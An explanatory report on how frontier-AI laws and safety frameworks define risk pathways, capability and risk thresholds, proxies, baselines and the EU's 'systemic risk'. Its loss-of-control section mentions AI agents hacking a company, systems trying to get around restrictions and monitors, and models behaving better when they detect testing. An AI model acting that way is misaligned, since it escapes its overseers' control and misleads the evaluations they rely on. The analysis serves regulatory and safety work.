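# How regulators can specify risk pathways and thresholds for frontier AI models in legal text

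## What does a law on frontier AI models have to specify?

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models because of the severe harms those models might cause. These harms include a biological weapon that a model helps someone build, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a model that evades its developer's control. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had enacted such laws, and a federal bill was pending in the US Congress. The duties are fairly ordinary: test the model, document how the company handles severe risks, and report serious incidents. It is harder to specify when a duty begins and which harm it guards against, in words that a developer can follow and a regulator or court can check.

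### Frontier models, and why the law reaches them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, classes frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to build, and can then power many applications.

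The boundary of the "frontier" category moves as AI models improve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines frontier systems as those that match or exceed "the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It points out that an earlier official definition had said "today's most advanced models". Dropping "today's" lets the definition keep up with the technology. The paper's own examples from June 2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, none of which is near the frontier in 2026. This definition works in a research paper, but a statute needs to be more precise. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a company that cannot tell whether the law covers its model will either spend money on duties it does not have or miss duties it does have and pay the penalty.

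The developer of a frontier model is a convenient place to put legal duties, because much of the risk could depend on a few decisions at a few companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release the resulting model. The EU AI Act regulates some uses of AI by banning certain practices outright, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and by setting rules for "high-risk" systems. Rules on use alone would leave gaps, because nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. Its developer cannot readily predict its capabilities before building it, and may not know all of them afterwards. Many of the capabilities are also dual-use. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a model that helps scientists develop new drugs might also help terrorists develop new toxins, and terrorists would ignore rules on its use.

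AI models can also cause harm with no customer involved. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI itself was running hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) connects the incident with several bills then before Congress. A law that covered only the businesses deploying AI products would have barely applied to the hack.

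However, the developer controls only some of the factors that affect the risk. The number of people who want to misuse a model, their competence, and society's preparedness also affect it, and none of these is a property of the model. A law about models therefore regulates something at least one step removed from the harm, which causes much of the difficulty in drafting it.

### The laws and their status in December 2026

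- The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has bound providers of general-purpose models since August 2025 and puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale risks of the most capable ones; its Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can sign to show how they comply.
- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, meaning a document that states the developer's own thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks.
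- New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315 is law but does not apply until the start of 2027, when it will add independent audits to much the same requirements, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports.
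- The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is only a bill: its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and in September it sat with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, said that it would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the bill itself. Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes. If Congress does not pass the bill before the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

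### Five things the text must settle

Whatever its politics, a law of this kind has to answer five questions.

1. Which models or developers does it cover?
2. Which harms count?
3. By what pathway does a model lead to such a harm?
4. At what level of capability or risk does a duty begin?
5. Who decides, and on what evidence?

The difference between a hazard and a risk is easier to see in a chemical plant that stores chlorine in pressurised tanks on the edge of a town. The chlorine is a hazard, which means it can cause harm, whether or not it ever does. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so the same tanks in an empty desert would be the same hazard but a much smaller risk.

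A law on frontier AI models needs a coverage trigger, the test that decides whom it applies to, so that regulators don't have to inspect everyone whose activity carries a slight risk. Bommasani and colleagues give an example from American air pollution law. The Clean Air Act's permit programme covers a chemical plant that emits, or has the potential to emit, 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant; for facilities outside a list of specific categories, the threshold is 250 tons. Because the test includes potential emissions, a plant can be covered before it has released anything. Frontier laws do something similar when they base coverage on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Passing the trigger is a reason to examine a plant or a model, but it does not show that either is dangerous.

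The law must also specify which harms it covers. Chlorine can kill residents, burn a worker's hands or poison a river, and a law on major accidents will usually leave the worker's burns to workplace law. Frontier AI laws limit the harms they cover in a similar way. New York's definition of "catastrophic risk", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), requires more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses.

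A risk pathway is the chain of events from a hazard to the harm. At a chemical plant, a valve corrodes, gas escapes, the wind carries it over nearby houses, and residents breathe it before they can get indoors. An inspector can examine the links in this chain by checking the thickness of the valve, the gas alarm, the wind records and the siren, whereas a general rule that the plant must not endanger the town doesn't specify what to check. For an AI model, the chain might start with instructions that a novice can follow, continue with buying materials and producing a pathogen, and end with its release in a city. A pathway becomes a risk model once someone attaches evidence or estimates to each link. Koessler and colleagues warn that a comprehensive risk model, covering every possible pathway, is extremely difficult to build for a general-purpose technology, and suggest starting with a few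 key scenarios.

The fourth question, about levels, is where terms are most easily confused. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a specified safeguard or duty applies. For the plant, such a rule might require the owner to fit automatic shut-off valves once a single tank failure could release ten tonnes of gas in an hour, however unlikely that failure is. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of given severity over a given period. Britain's nuclear industry has two: a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and below 1 in a million it is "broadly acceptable". OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used the name "risk thresholds" for levels defined by what a model could do, so readers of these documents have to check what each threshold measures.

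Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes a typical capability threshold, which is met when an AI system can give clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. The brief reports that developers' frameworks mostly use thresholds of this type because capabilities are easier to measure than probabilities are to estimate without a historical record. But a threshold based only on whether a capability could cause a disaster, and not on how likely the disaster is, may be too strict, because other factors, such as malicious actors' lack of access or good public defences, can prevent the disaster.

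Suppose the plant now has its valves and alarms. Some risk remains, and the acceptance criterion is the rule for deciding whether that risk is low enough for the plant to operate. It can be a risk threshold or another kind of rule, such as a requirement that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" or that the owner use the best available technology. The capability threshold determines only when the owner must fit the valves, so a law can easily specify either one without the other.

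Last, the law has to specify who applies all this. It could be the plant's own engineer, working from the company's calculations, an inspector with a right of entry, or a judge after an accident. The choice matters because companies have strong incentives to argue, after the fact, that the risk they took was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give this as a reason to set the limit beforehand, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set it. The texts assign responsibility very differently. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. SB 53 leaves the design of risk management to the developer. According to WLRN's summary, the FRONTIER bill would have a federal official license independent organisations to assess companies' practices, and would let the commerce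 secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk".

### Proxies

The chlorine law is meant to prevent deaths among residents. An inspector cannot measure future deaths but can measure the tonnes of chlorine in a tank. That tonnage is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the law is meant to control. Frontier AI laws stack one proxy on another. Training compute stands in for capability, because models that take more compute to train have tended to be more capable, and capability stands in for risk. Koessler and colleagues rate capability an "imperfect" proxy for risk and compute a "very imperfect" one. A compute threshold can miss a small model with dangerous abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have only harmless ones, so both their paper and the Frontier Model Forum's brief would use compute only as a first filter.

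Proxies can also stop serving their original purpose. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that definitions with several nested layers of proxy are especially prone to this, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the chlorine rules begin at 100 tonnes, for example, an owner may keep 99 tonnes on each of two neighbouring sites. A fixed compute threshold in a statute also becomes less effective without anyone evading it. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so the threshold gradually misses models that its drafters meant to cover.

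Most risks vary continuously, so even a threshold based on a good proxy treats nearly identical risks differently. A 100-tonne threshold for chlorine, for example, separates 99 tonnes from 101, though the two amounts are about equally deadly. Bommasani and colleagues, who observe this continuity, conclude that thresholds are often imperfect but necessary. They say legislators should choose a metric that fits the purpose of the duty and leave themselves a way to replace both the metric and the number later.

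### Rules and standards

A law can set a rule, such as "no more than 50 km/h", or a standard, such as "drive safely". Drivers can check their compliance with the rule on the dashboard and the police can check it with a radar gun, so there is little to dispute. But the rule also permits 50 km/h on black ice and prohibits 55 km/h on an empty road at dawn. The standard requires drivers to slow down on ice, but a driver may not learn what "safely" meant until a judge decides after a crash.

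President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, combined a broad definition with a technical threshold. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". Until the Department of Commerce could write technical conditions, the order set a temporary threshold, which for general-purpose models was more than 10^26 operations of training compute. A developer can work out before training begins whether a model will exceed that threshold. Applying the broader definition requires judging what counts as a high level and a serious risk, and experts might reasonably disagree. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains the reasoning for combining the two approaches in statutes and regulations generally. The legislature states the aim in general terms, with the democratic authority of a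 statute, and an agency turns it into figures that it can update much faster than the legislature could.

A rule can be precise and still target the wrong thing. The compute threshold, for example, is linked to the harm only through two proxies. The standard "serious risk to security" names the actual concern but is hard to test. Drafters can choose between a rule and a standard separately for each of the five questions, and enacted laws combine them even within a single definition. New York's definition includes a casualty threshold, which is a rule, and also requires that the risk be "foreseeable and material", which is a standard.

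The American states have so far mostly declined to write either kind of norm in detail for the level at which safeguards begin, and instead require developers to publish their own. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, defends starting with compulsory disclosure on the grounds that detailed rules would fall behind the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature that acts early may entrench ineffective policies and one that waits may leave society exposed to serious risks. On its account, SB 53 responds by trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify the claims. This is a reasonable way to act under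 ignorance, but it makes the operative threshold whatever the company wrote in its framework, and if that is vague, the public body has very little to verify.

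## What makes a risk pathway concrete enough to check?

A safety framework might state that a model "could increase the risk of cyberattacks on hospitals". No test result could disprove this claim, because almost any useful software increases that risk slightly. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of "meaningful uplift", developers' term for the help a model gives to someone making a biological weapon. They think the phrase refers to a real concern but gives regulators no quantity they could enforce consistently.

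To make a risk pathway checkable, regulators have to specify what the model can do or tends to do, who uses it and with what access, which events follow, what harm results, and the baseline for comparison. For each of these, they also have to specify an observation that would count for or against it. The table applies this to the hospital example, using invented details.

| Part of the pathway | Loose version | Checkable version | What would count against it |
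| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model property | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | The model can carry out most steps of an intrusion into a typical hospital network without expert help | The model fails in a realistic test network, even with good tools and a large budget |
| Actor and access | "Malicious actors" | Criminal groups that have already extorted small firms and can use the model through its public interface | Testers posing as such groups cannot get useful help past the developer's identity checks and monitoring |
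| Intermediate events | "Enables attacks" | A group gets in, reaches the systems that support patient care, and locks them before staff respond | In exercises, hospital staff isolate those systems in time |
| Harm | "Severe disruption" | Patients die because emergency departments close for several days | Records of past closures show no rise in deaths |
| Baseline | None | The same groups, with the tools they had before the model's release | In a matched trial, groups without the model do equally well |

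Developers' own tests mostly cover the model property. If a model fails them, this chain of events probably can't start, but if it passes, someone still has to check the criminals' access and the hospital's response. This is why Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources" rather than risks.

The risk a model adds can depend heavily on who uses it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone attacker mainly gets information and troubleshooting from a model, and still lacks expertise and practical skill. An organised group can pool its members' skills to act on the same information. Insiders can get around identity checks and monitoring, so safeguards built into the model do less to stop them. A state programme may gain little in relative terms because it already employs specialists, although even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.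 A pathway that refers only to "malicious actors" covers all of these, but a test on one group is weak evidence about the others.

### Building a risk model

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modelling into scenario building, which sets out the pathway, and risk estimation, which attaches likelihoods and amounts of harm to its steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They choose scenarios, break each into parts, and estimate every part for a world without AI models. Then they pick measurable indicators of a model's ability, usually benchmark scores, ask experts how a given score would change each part, and combine the answers into an overall estimate.

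Even choosing the scenarios takes a lot of judgement. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combined lists of attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 possible scenarios. They narrowed these down using historical attacks and by discarding implausible pairings, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. They then favoured scenarios where a model seemed likely to make the most difference.

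Engineers use two standard diagrams to break a scenario into events. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. For the chlorine plant described earlier, it would start with residents breathing the gas and trace that back to a leaking tank and a siren that failed or sounded too late. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a corroded valve giving way, and branches forwards depending on whether each protection works. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of both.

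If an attack needs every step to succeed, the modeller multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If any one of several routes is enough, the modeller works out the chance that they all fail and subtracts it from one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intruder who can get into a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If those routes worked 10% and 20% of the time, independently of each other, at least one would work 28% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

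Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a pathway gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose that 10% of attackers can manage each of two steps. If the steps need unrelated skills, about 1% of attackers will manage both. If they need the same skill, the same 10% will manage both. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, even though an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. Correcting for this quickly becomes laborious, because a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. A regulator reviewing a developer's estimate could reasonably start by checking whether it assumes independence, since doing so wrongly in this example understates the risk tenfold.

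It is also unclear how finely to divide a scenario. Murray and colleagues find that narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match to a test. But a list of specific steps leaves out routes that an expert's single broad estimate would have covered implicitly. Several of the 22 specialists at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper doubted that extra detail was worth adding while the data are so poor, because a complicated tree of guesses can look more accurate than it is.

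Most of the numbers come from experts because there are few incidents to count. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert makes an estimate alone, the group discusses the results, everyone revises, and the researchers combine the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The questions refer to tests someone could run. For example, if this were the hardest coding task a model could solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access would develop this type of malware? A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and recalculates the result to produce a range of outcomes instead of a single figure.

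The same researchers tested whether expert review catches mistakes. They sent a cybersecurity specialist twelve probability estimates, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but the test used only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of real attacks to compare against. They also tried using language models in place of human experts, who are scarce. Jackson and colleagues see some promise in this but worry that it is circular, because the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed.

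Murray and colleagues favour numbers partly because they are easier to prove wrong. If a developer predicts that a model will increase damages tenfold and damages stay flat, someone can go back and look for the error, whereas a prediction that damages will rise "significantly" could fit almost any outcome. Verbal ratings that each stand for a range of probabilities are a middle course. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which studies how smaller wars might affect AI risk, splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity. It rates the change in each on a scale of this kind, taken from British intelligence assessments. For the pathway in which AI capabilities spread, it rates an increase in the success rate as "highly likely" and an increase in attempts as "unlikely". These ratings are rough, but a reader can see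 from them which link to examine.

### A biological example in numbers

Suppose that, without AI models, novices attempt a biological attack once every five years and 1% of attempts succeed. There would then be one successful attack every 500 years. Both figures are invented. Estimating what a model adds requires evidence on how much better novices do with its help.

That evidence usually comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that such studies are common for biological and similar weapons because there are no reliable risk estimates for rare disasters. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe theirs as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind in a physical laboratory.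 They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

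The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four did so with models (5.2%) and five with the internet only (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. This doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. At the actual completion rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Success rates were higher with models in four of the five tasks, and people with models generally got further through the intermediate steps. The researchers pooled the results in an analysis they designed after seeing the data, and estimated that a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

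Applying this to the invented baseline gives 0.0028 successful attacks a year, with a range of 0.0015 to 0.0052. The central estimate is therefore that the model adds 0.0008 attacks a year, but the range includes a small reduction. A risk model cannot show whether that increase is tolerable.

The calculation would be badly wrong as an estimate of the risk from today's models. It treats uplift on one task as uplift on a whole attempt, although an attempt requires many tasks. Applying the factor of 1.4 to three tasks in a row would multiply the chance of success by about 2.7, yet the same statistical analysis estimated the effect on completing the three core tasks at only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). So a drafter can't calculate uplift on an attempt by applying the typical factor either once or three times. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it treated the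 tasks as separate exercises instead of one project. It also couldn't show whether models would encourage more people to try, which would change the 0.2.

The models have also changed since the trial. By April 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7, and novices may have become better at using such tools. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. However, participants used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so a member of the public might have got less help.

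*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains a fuller version of this calculation. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, uses six parameters, from the number of people with relevant training to the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic. He puts the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if models reach two specified levels of ability and nobody adds safeguards. His 90% ranges, 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%, overlap heavily. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the work and gave lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

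Regulators may find Righetti's definitions of those levels of ability more useful than the probabilities. One definition requires a model to raise the share of science graduates who succeed at a specified laboratory task by ten percentage points in a randomised trial. Researchers could run that trial and find that a model falls short. The trial by Hong and colleagues used different tasks and mostly undergraduates, so it doesn't settle whether a model meets this definition, but it is the right kind of evidence. Turning such a result into a legal test would take further drafting.

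Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common biological threshold for all developers. They set out the stages of an attack but assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm, and they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a quantitative minimum.

Even a correct estimate would be almost impossible to confirm by counting attacks. At 0.002 attacks a year, the chance of at least one in a decade is about 2%, and at 0.0028 it is about 2.8%. Ten years without an attack would therefore give a regulator almost no evidence about which figure was right. Jackson and colleagues see the same problem across catastrophic AI risks, because validating a risk model requires the outcomes it is meant to help avoid. The individual links are easier to check, because trials and exercises can produce evidence on them within months. A reviewer can also vary each input to see how much the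 result depends on it. In this example, doubling the invented rate of attempts doubles the result, so that guess deserves at least as much scrutiny as the trial.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The extra 0.0008 attacks a year is the marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. A limit on marginal risk means little unless the text specifies what the baseline includes. In Koessler and colleagues' example of a risk threshold, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not "increase by more than" a set number of percentage points. A court applying that wording would have to decide what baseline to measure the increase from.

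Developers' frameworks differ in what they compare a model against. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a model's biological assistance with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world "without generative AI" as its baseline. OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no comparison.

A fixed baseline such as 2021 keeps its meaning as models improve, but becomes harder to observe. To create an internet-only group in 2025, Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI occasionally. Jackson and colleagues expect records of attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt it unnoticed. Studies with recruited participants might then be the only way to measure uplift. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) adds that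 credible baselines are hard to set because biological data are uncertain and hands-on knowledge, which is difficult to measure, plays a role.

The alternative is a moving baseline, which is whatever attackers can already get, including rival models. A reasonable argument for this is that one developer's decision to withhold a model changes little if anyone can download another that gives the same help. But small increases add up. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the risk by up to 25% over what is already available, and five models in a row each raise it by 20%. Every developer has complied, yet the risk is about two and a half times its original level. Measuring the fifth model against a fixed baseline would show the whole rise, but would attribute all of it to the fifth developer, including help that the first four had already made available. A law could require both figures, so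 that a regulator could see one model's contribution and the cumulative change.

The size of the baseline also matters when a limit is a percentage. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion in annual worldwide damages, with an uncertainty range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. A 20% increase would be $100 billion on the worldwide figure and $3.3 billion on the FBI's.

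### Loss of control

In the hospital and biological examples, a human attacker intends the harm. If an AI system evades its developer's control, there may be no such person, but many methods assume one. Touzet and colleagues note that threat modelling, the branch of risk modelling used for crime and terrorism, usually assumes an adversary who means to cause harm. Murray and colleagues quote a formula from Wisakanto and others that multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. For loss of control, the second probability would have to become something like the probability that the system itself acts against its developer's instructions. That depends on how training has shaped the system and what situations it meets, and historical data on criminals or terrorists don't help to estimate it.

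The baseline also stops working for loss of control. If the developer had never built a system, the probability of losing control of it would be zero, so its marginal risk is its whole risk and can't be expressed as a multiple, such as 1.4, of the baseline. Historical records offer little help, since Jackson and colleagues find no analogues from which to map loss-of-control scenarios. Loss of control also has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattackers' methods that different teams can use to describe the same steps.

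A loss-of-control pathway can still have checkable links. It specifies deployment conditions in place of an actor: what tools and networks the system can reach, how long it runs without supervision, and who can stop it. A modeller can count how often the system runs under those conditions instead of counting attackers. The developer can test how often the system tries to get around its restrictions, how often monitors notice, and whether staff can then shut it down. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 provides real evidence on the early links, but much less on later ones, such as whether a developer could lose the ability to stop a system altogether.

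Test results on these links need more caution than results on a hacker's success rate. Workshop participants raised the problem of evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, a low rate of misbehaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

Anterola and colleagues think automated AI research could worsen loss of control and several other risks. They propose measuring the rate of AI progress, establishing its past trend, and applying a threshold when a new model breaks that trend, rather than modeling a route to harm. An auditor could check this without having to accept any particular disaster scenario. But the rate of progress is only a proxy for risk, so a developer could lose control of a system while progress stayed on trend.

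### Pathways that nobody listed

A law that lists pathways protects people only against the ones its drafters thought of. Nuclear engineers know their components and can identify most of the ways a reactor fails. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of general-purpose AI systems in open-ended environments. They report the workshop's view that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of it. No objective standard exists for when a set of scenarios is large enough. A statutory list may also weaken developers' incentive to look for other pathways, since they can comply by addressing only the listed ones.

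This is a serious objection to relying on a list alone, but a weaker argument against having one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. An incomplete list would at least require them to start doing so.

Regulators can cover the remaining pathways with a residual category, such as "any other pathway to comparable harm". This is easy to write and leaves no gaps, but neither developers nor inspectors can tell in advance what to test for. The wording is more useful for duties that begin after something has gone wrong, such as incident reporting, because by then the pathway is visible.

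Regulators could also require developers to search for new pathways. Jackson and colleagues describe a method, also from Wisakanto and others, in which assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the areas of life where it could do damage. They trace events forwards from features of the system and backwards from possible harms. A regulator could check whether a developer had done this, who took part, and what happened to the results, although nobody could confirm that the search had found everything. Murray and colleagues warn that the method can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The developer will have to drop most of them, so it should also be required to explain its choices. Otherwise, it could drop a pathway because it was inconvenient.

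Outcome-based wording names the harm instead of listing the routes to it, so it also covers unexpected routes. Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as outcome-based. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's lower cyber threshold, "High", without crossing Google DeepMind's. But to apply outcome-based wording before release, someone has to estimate the harm from all routes together, including the ones nobody has thought of. The developer's risk model will therefore omit unforeseen routes, just as the statute's list did.

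Before release, a duty to search seems the most promising of these options, because it alone directly requires developers to look for pathways the list leaves out. It would still need a list to give developers and inspectors a definite minimum. If developers found a credible new pathway, the regulator could add it to the list, along with the observations that would count against it.

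## How does EU law define systemic risk?

The EU's rules on risk pathways are split between the AI Act, which is binding, and the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The Act defines systemic risk in one sentence, and that definition determines which risks a provider's legal duties cover. The Code sets out a procedure for identifying those risks, tracing how they might arise, and deciding whether they are acceptable. Nearly everything an inspector would need to check a pathway is in the Code.

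Article 55 of the Act contains the binding duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*), whether those risks come from developing, marketing or using a model. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, finds it unclear what this last duty means in practice. Article 55 does not describe any harm or how one could arise, so providers have to use the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) to work out what to assess.

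### The wording of Article 3(65)

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the AI Act's definitions, defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has "a significant impact on the Union market", and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The term comes from finance, where it instead means the danger that one failure sets off others until a whole system breaks down, as when a bank's collapse ruins the banks that lent to it.

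To show that a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, a provider or regulator would need to compare frontier models with less advanced ones. For example, they could run an uplift study in which some people use a frontier model and others use a model from two years earlier. If the older model helps just as much, the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. This requirement therefore works rather like a test of marginal risk over less advanced models, although the Act never states a baseline.

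The Act also does not settle how exclusive the link between a risk and frontier models' capabilities must be. States built biological weapons long before AI models existed, so hardly any risk qualifies if "specific" means that only frontier models create it, whereas many do if the risk only has to grow with capability. The Code suggests a reading between these two. It treats growth with capability as a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risks and specificity as an "essential" one, but does not explain what specificity requires beyond that growth.

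Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider a looser reading, in which high-impact capabilities include any ability of the most advanced models, even one that older models share, such as writing text. Large-scale discrimination and the mass production of false statements could then be systemic risks. They would welcome that result but concede that the law hardly supports it, because the Act connects high-impact capabilities with benchmark scores and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. They add that the Commission's guidelines seem to assume that only the most advanced models have these capabilities.

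### Why "high-impact" says nothing about harm

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Evaluators can collect evidence of this fairly easily by running the same benchmarks on several models. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. But the definition doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a model matches them if it equals them in biology but trails them in everything else.

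The test for "high-impact" capabilities is how a model ranks against other models, not what effects it could have. The best model in the world would meet the test even if it could do little more than write short poems and summarise letters. A model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen could stop meeting it once rival models had moved far enough ahead, even though it remained just as able to coach the novice. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the definition recursive because it measures capabilities only against the level that capabilities have already reached.

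Anything in the definition about harm must therefore come from the rest of Article 3(65). Yet the European Commission's *Recital 111* partly makes that text unnecessary by treating high-impact capabilities as enough. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no duties.) According to the recital, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also pose a systemic risk in the sense of Article 3(65) before the extra duties apply to it. Their rule is more sensible, but the recital's wording is against it.

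The ranking also changes every few months. *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's safety chapter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes a July 2025 statement by the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Newer models have since overtaken all three. If "most advanced" means most advanced today, these models could drop out of the category even if their abilities and users stay the same.

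Hacker and colleagues think this would be perverse, because developers tend to do less safety work on older models, so the duties might lapse just as the models became more dangerous. They would tie the phrase to a largely fixed level, such as the frontier when the Act entered into force. By their account, the Commission's guidelines reject any fixed level. More unremarkable models would also pass a fixed level each year, and the risks specific to that level would no longer have much to do with the frontier.

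### The market and the value chain

A risk can have a significant impact on the Union market because of the model's reach, which is measured by counting users. According to Hacker and colleagues, Annex XIII of the Act allows regulators to presume sufficient reach once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU. The impact can also come from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. An incident report could establish an actual effect, but to establish a foreseeable one, the provider would need something like the risk models described earlier.

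The definition doesn't specify how large an impact has to be. Article 3's definition of a "serious incident" does include a harm that anyone can check, since a malfunction qualifies if it causes one death. But that definition covers events that have already happened, so a provider can't use it to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths is a systemic risk.

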